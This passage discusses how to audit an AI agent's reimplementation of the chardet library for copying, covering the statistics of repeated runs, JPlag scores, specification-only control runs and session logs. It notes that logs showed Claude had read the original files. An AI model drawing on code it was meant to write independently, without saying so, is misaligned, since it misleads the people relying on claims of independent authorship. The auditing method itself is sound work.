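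Three runs can reveal large variation but are too few to rule it out. If all three score low, up to 63 percent of future runs could still score high (at 95 percent confidence). That limit falls to 26 percent if ten runs all score low, and to about 10 percent if 30 do.

Repeating the JPlag comparison on an existing program would only give the same score, which for chardet 7.0.0 is 1.29 percent. An auditor could instead have an agent write the library many times with the old code in view and many times from a specification alone, then compare how often each group scores that low. The score is worthless as evidence if both groups do so equally often, but it is fairly good evidence that the old code was not in view if the specification-only group does so ten times as often. The most important gap in the study by Moumoula and colleagues is that it did not include runs from a specification alone.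 Such runs would still not be fully independent if the model had trained on the original, so programs written by people who had never read it would be a useful further control.

The auditor should also ask for the record of how the code was produced, including the session logs and the files the agent could open. Moumoula and colleagues learned only from this record that their agents had access to the original. Logs can be incomplete, and they cannot show what a model learned in training, but in the chardet case they revealed which old files Claude had read.
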